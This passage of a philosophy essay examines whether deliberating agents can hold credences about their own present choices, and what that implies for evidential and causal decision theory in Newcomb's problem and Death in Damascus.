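Marušić's book also claims that you evade responsibility for a free action if you predict it. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, objects with the example of someone who expects to say something cruel if he phones his mother on Mother's Day, and therefore sends an email. The man doesn't deny that he would be responsible for the cruel remark; he only doubts that a decision to be kind, made now, would last through the call. White's objection seems right, but neither his example nor the marathon settles the dispute about the diner, because both concern choices the agent will make later, and Liu and Price allow credences about those. The runner can enter the race today, but she can't choose today to train on a wet morning in three months. Vavova herself considers the choice of wine too easy to be troubling.

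### Confident but undecided

Hieronymi's example of the friend who is sure that you will adopt a child concerns a present choice. In her April 2026 draft, she uses such cases to attack the idea that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints. She accepts that a prediction can't take the place of a decision. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your prediction won't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to, for reasons such as wanting some exercise. But she thinks you need not stop believing them while you decide.

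One might object that you can decide about the future only if it is open, and that it isn't open if you are certain what will happen. Hieronymi replies by distinguishing what is certain from what is beyond your influence. A genetic condition might have a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, so the outcome is uncertain but not up to you. In the adoption case, the outcome depends on your decision, and you can be confident about it because you are confident about what you will decide. If she is right that you can even be certain, the weak thesis is false too.

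She admits that if you predicted your choice by considering the reasons for adopting, you might end up deciding to adopt. This is why the example relies on your friend's word.

Liu and Price could compare the friend to the phone and say that the prediction is hers, not yours. But you have accepted it, and Hieronymi adds that you may have made some plans based on it. So the confidence is yours, and it isn't muted, because it has some of the normal functions of a credence.

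They could also say that you formed the credence before you began to deliberate, and that DATE allows you to keep it. But this concedes that a deliberating agent can have an evidence-based credence about her present choice, so the strong thesis is false. The narrower thesis may also be false if, as Hieronymi thinks, your confidence in the prediction can grow while you deliberate. Liu and Price could attribute some of this growth to your moving towards a decision. But you may also be treating your own change of mind as evidence that your friend knows you well and is reliable.

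Liu and Price's best reply may be that you alternate between weighing the reasons for adopting and considering your friend's judgment, never doing both at once. Hieronymi doesn't rule this out, and mostly relies on the point that it seems unnatural and unnecessary for you to lose touch with the prediction when you choose. But even if you alternate, you could still have the credence while you weigh the reasons, without attending to it. And if you can't do both at once only because your attention is limited, Liu and Price are again left with a practical explanation, when transparency was meant to provide a categorical one.

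## What the thesis means for decision theory and Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which *Heart of DARCness* doesn't analyse, your choice is strong evidence about something you apparently can't affect. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether such evidence should influence what you choose. A ban on act credences could matter to the problem only if theories of rational choice use them, and Spohn argued in 1977 that such theories shouldn't.

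### Do act credences do any work?

Spohn reasons that the diner will choose the wine she likes most. How much she likes each wine depends on what she expects from it, not on how likely she thinks she is to order it. Since her act credences make no difference to what she chooses, nobody could work them out from her choices. Spohn concludes that they don't belong in a model of decision-making.

Hájek replies that some theories do use them. One is evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they indicate about outcomes. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the value of an act is an average over the possible states of the world, with each state weighted by its probability given the act. The usual definition of this conditional probability is

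P(S given A) = P(S and A) ÷ P(A),

which requires a probability for the act. But one can also treat conditional probability as basic. Ramsey thought you could have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite one in p, and Hájek himself prefers this approach. The diner can then be 90% confident that she will sleep well if she orders white, without having any credence that she will order it.

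Brian Skyrms's theory (1990) is harder to accommodate, because it treats deliberation largely as revising act credences. An agent starts with some credence in each option and raises her credence in those that are better than average. The philosopher James Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a simple version of the rule. You multiply your credence in each option by the option's value, then divide by the average value of all the options, weighted by your current credences. Suppose the diner starts with a credence of 0.5 in red, worth 10, and 0.5 in white, worth 8. The average is 9, so her credence in red rises to 0.5 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 0.56. It rises to 0.61 in the next round and approaches 1 as the rounds continue. Frank Arntzenius has built a decision theory on the same process, and in his theory deliberation can also end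 with credences well short of 1.

Spohn could answer that these credences are still idle. Red is worth 10 and white 8 in every round, so the diner could have ordered red at the start. Her act credences would affect the choice only if the values of the wines depended on them. Hájek says that credences might exist even if they are idle. He compares them to preferences, an idea he borrows from Edward Elliott. You can prefer one event to another even when both are beyond your control and the preference plays no part in your decision.

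### Joyce's dispute with Levi

In 2002, Joyce argued against Levi that deliberation requires prediction. He distinguishes an act from the decision to do it. If the diner thinks she controls what she orders, she is certain that she will order red if she decides to. Her credence that she will order red therefore depends on her credence that she will decide to. Joyce follows David Velleman in holding that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. As red comes to look better, the diner grows more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence is evidence that she will. When she is certain, she has decided, and her intention to order red consists partly in this belief.

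In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) defends the *evidential autonomy thesis*, which says that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she already had. The diner's past orders may make red 70% likely, but she can still become certain that she will order white by deciding to. Like defenders of the DARC thesis, Joyce applies this only to the choice the agent is making now.

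Liu and Price argue in their companion paper that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, so for him the diner predicts her order as she decides on it. Levi reserves "prediction" for an opinion based on evidence. He wouldn't deny that the diner can form an intention to order red, and Joyce doesn't think she must base it on her past orders. Ramsey's position is also close to Joyce's, but he allows the diner a belief about her order once she has formed the intention, whereas Joyce treats the belief as part of the intention.

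Liu and Price use a coin whose faces read "The result is Heads" and "The result is Tails" to show that self-fulfilment alone doesn't explain evidential autonomy. Whichever face lands up, its statement will be true, but we can still have evidence about the toss beforehand. They explain the autonomy by transparency, so they hold that the diner must ignore her earlier evidence, whereas Joyce says only that she may.

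That difference looks like more than a matter of wording. If the diner may ignore her past orders, presumably she may also consult them and have a 70% credence in red, which the strong thesis rules out. In his 2009 lecture slides, Joyce also describes act probabilities during deliberation as "just predictions about future behavior". The reconciliation works for the claim that intentions involve beliefs, but it doesn't cover all of Joyce's uses of act credences.

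### Can a prediction be a reason?

Joyce agrees with Spohn that the probability of an act is never a reason for doing it. He says it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely (or unlikely) to do A, so I should". Amanda Askell offers a counterexample in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* Her character Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own. Suppose red wine is worth 10 to him and white 8, and defying a prediction is worth another 3. If he predicted at lunchtime that he would drink red, white is worth 11 to him and red only 10, so he should order white. Given his tastes, this seems to be good reasoning.

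Liu and Price discuss a similar case in a footnote, in which someone does what she predicted in order to prove herself right. They distinguish using a credence from mentioning it. Her reason for acting is that she once held the credence, and she can remember this without holding it now. The same is true of Bob if he is defying his lunchtime prediction.

The case is harder if Bob wants to defy whatever he expects *now*. When he expects to order red, he has a reason to order white. Once he notices this, he should expect to order white, which gives him a reason to order red. The same problem arises with other people's predictions. Askell imagines a machine that predicts Bob's choices with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its forecasts, but he can refute any forecast he does see. Bob's credence undermines itself because he is contrary, so the case doesn't show that a current credence can't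 serve as a reason. If a diner enjoys being right about herself, expecting to order red gives her a reason to order it, which strengthens her expectation.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor examined you earlier. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Suppose she is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of the people who take two.

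Evidential decision theory values the options as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These sums use your credence that the opaque box is full given each choice and don't require a credence about which choice you will make. So as long as conditional probability is basic, the DARC thesis doesn't affect the evidential argument for taking one box.

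Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. On the usual view, you can't now change what is in the opaque box, so the theory uses your overall credence that the box is full. If p is your credence that you will take one box, that overall credence is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p).

| p | Credence that the opaque box is full | Causal value of one box | Causal value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
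| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |

The strong thesis oddly implies that if you have no credence p, you can't have a credence about what is in the opaque box either, even though the predictor fixed its contents before you began to deliberate. But this doesn't affect the causal argument, because taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher for every value of p. The ban on act credences therefore doesn't by itself settle Newcomb's problem.

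The thesis could still matter to attempts to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes an argument by Ellery Eells that whatever links your choice to the prediction must work through your beliefs and desires. If you know these fully, your choice gives you no further evidence about the opaque box, so evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. Simon Huttegger has proposed that you acquire this knowledge by revising your act credences in the way Skyrms describes, which you couldn't do if you had no act credences.

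Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines the problem to exclude Eells's solution. He requires that nothing you know while deliberating, including any inclination you notice, should change how reliable you think the prediction is given your choice. He still defends taking both boxes when the predictor uses ordinary statistical patterns. The theories can disagree even when the predictor is not very accurate, because with these prizes evidential theory favours one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%.

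Evidential autonomy doesn't settle the matter either. Jeffrey came to think that people in Newcomb's problem know too much about the link between their acts and the prediction to see themselves as choosing freely, so they aren't really making decisions. Joyce replies that a deliberating agent can create new evidence about her own acts that outweighs the earlier correlations. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to evidential decision theory. Price also thinks free agents aren't bound by earlier evidence about their acts, but he favours taking one box.

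### Death in Damascus

Act credences matter more in a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous. Death tells you that he will come for you tomorrow in the city where he has predicted you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Suppose his predictions are 99% accurate, survival is worth 1 and death 0, and p is now your credence that you will stay.

If p is 0.7, your credence that Death will be in Damascus is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.696. On the causal theory, fleeing is then worth 0.696 and staying 0.304. If p is 0.3, the values are reversed. Without p, which the DARC thesis forbids, your credence that Death will be in Damascus could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, so the causal theory can't rank the two acts. Evidential theory doesn't need p, because your chance of survival is 1% given either act. In Khan's version fleeing also has a small disadvantage, so evidential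 theory recommends staying.

This is also a problem for Joyce's claim about fallacious reasoning. When p is 0.3, the causal theory favours staying because you are unlikely to stay. In his 2009 slides, Joyce accepts that what you are likely to do can be relevant if it affects your view of what your acts would cause. But he doesn't want you to act on the first values you calculate. If p is 0.7, noticing that fleeing looks better makes you more likely to flee. His rule for revising act credences lowers p to 0.7 × 0.304 ÷ 0.4216, or about 0.505, after one round. It settles at 0.5, where the two acts are equally good and he says you may do either.

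Liu and Price could accept much of this by treating the later values of p as the results of tentative decisions. They would object to a starting value based on evidence about your past behaviour, but the choice of starting value doesn't affect the result here, because p ends at 0.5 wherever it starts between 0 and 1.

In other cases, the result can depend on the credence you start with. Suppose Death is replaced by a benefactor who will save your life if you are in the city where she has predicted you will be, and that otherwise you will die. If p starts at 0.7, staying is worth 0.696 and fleeing 0.304, so p rises to 0.84 after one round and continues towards 1. If p starts at 0.3, it falls towards 0. Liu and Price would have to say that the starting value expresses a leaning rather than a prediction from evidence, which would be implausible if you had worked it out from your past travels.

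### Price on free acts and their causes

Price wrote in 1993 that agents treat free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. In 2007 he said that, from the agent's own perspective, there is no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek disagrees, and adds that she might have a credence about her choice even without evidence. For example, someone deciding whether to turn left or right in a maze could reasonably start by giving each option a probability of ½.

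If Price's 1993 view is right, evidential and causal decision theory shouldn't disagree about Newcomb's problem, and the dispute is about what counts as an effect. If the contents of the opaque box are not an effect of your choice, your credence that it is full should be the same whichever option you take, so evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. If the contents are an effect of your choice, causal theory should use the expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and so recommend taking one.

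Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that taking one box is rational, and that we may regard it as causing the predictor to have put the money there. They don't rely on the DARC thesis. They begin with Michael Dummett's example of a man who finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He does this for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Whatever is already in the envelope, he would save two pence by keeping quiet, but people who pay to say "Click!" receive no bills.

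A causal theorist can object that causes never come after their effects. Liu and Price then ask why a rational agent should care about causation in that sense, if ignoring it reliably pays. If the theorist instead defines causation by what it is rational to do to bring something about, she can't use it to decide whether taking one box is rational. Liu and Price also ask why a rational agent should care about the claim that you would have had $1,000 more if you had taken both boxes. Someone who takes one box can answer that the predictor would then have left the opaque box empty.

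Liu and Price don't think every correlation is a reason to act. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. People who give up smoking to avoid cancer will have the gene as often as those who carry on, so they lose a pleasure and gain nothing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, people who take one box do end up richer than people who take both.

Liu and Price also compare causation with chance, as Price did in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. David Lewis would treat this as an exception to his Principal Principle, while Ned Hall would say that the chance is no longer one half. Both would bet on tails. Liu and Price think we should likewise take one box, whether we call this an exception to causal decision theory or say that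 the choice causes the earlier prediction. They compare people who take both boxes to someone who sees tails in the crystal ball and still accepts an even bet on heads.

But the person who bets on heads loses, while the person who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than the opaque box contains. Dummett's example also differs from most versions of Newcomb's problem. He thought it rational to go on saying "Click!" only if there was no other causal explanation for the missing bills. A predictor who has examined you provides one, since she may have noticed something about you that also influences your choice. If she used only your age and school record, as one of Neal's predictors might, it is hard to see how taking one box now could affect her conclusion.

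Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would be different, because she could succeed only by simulating your thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, you couldn't tell whether you were the original or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box, without any backward causation.
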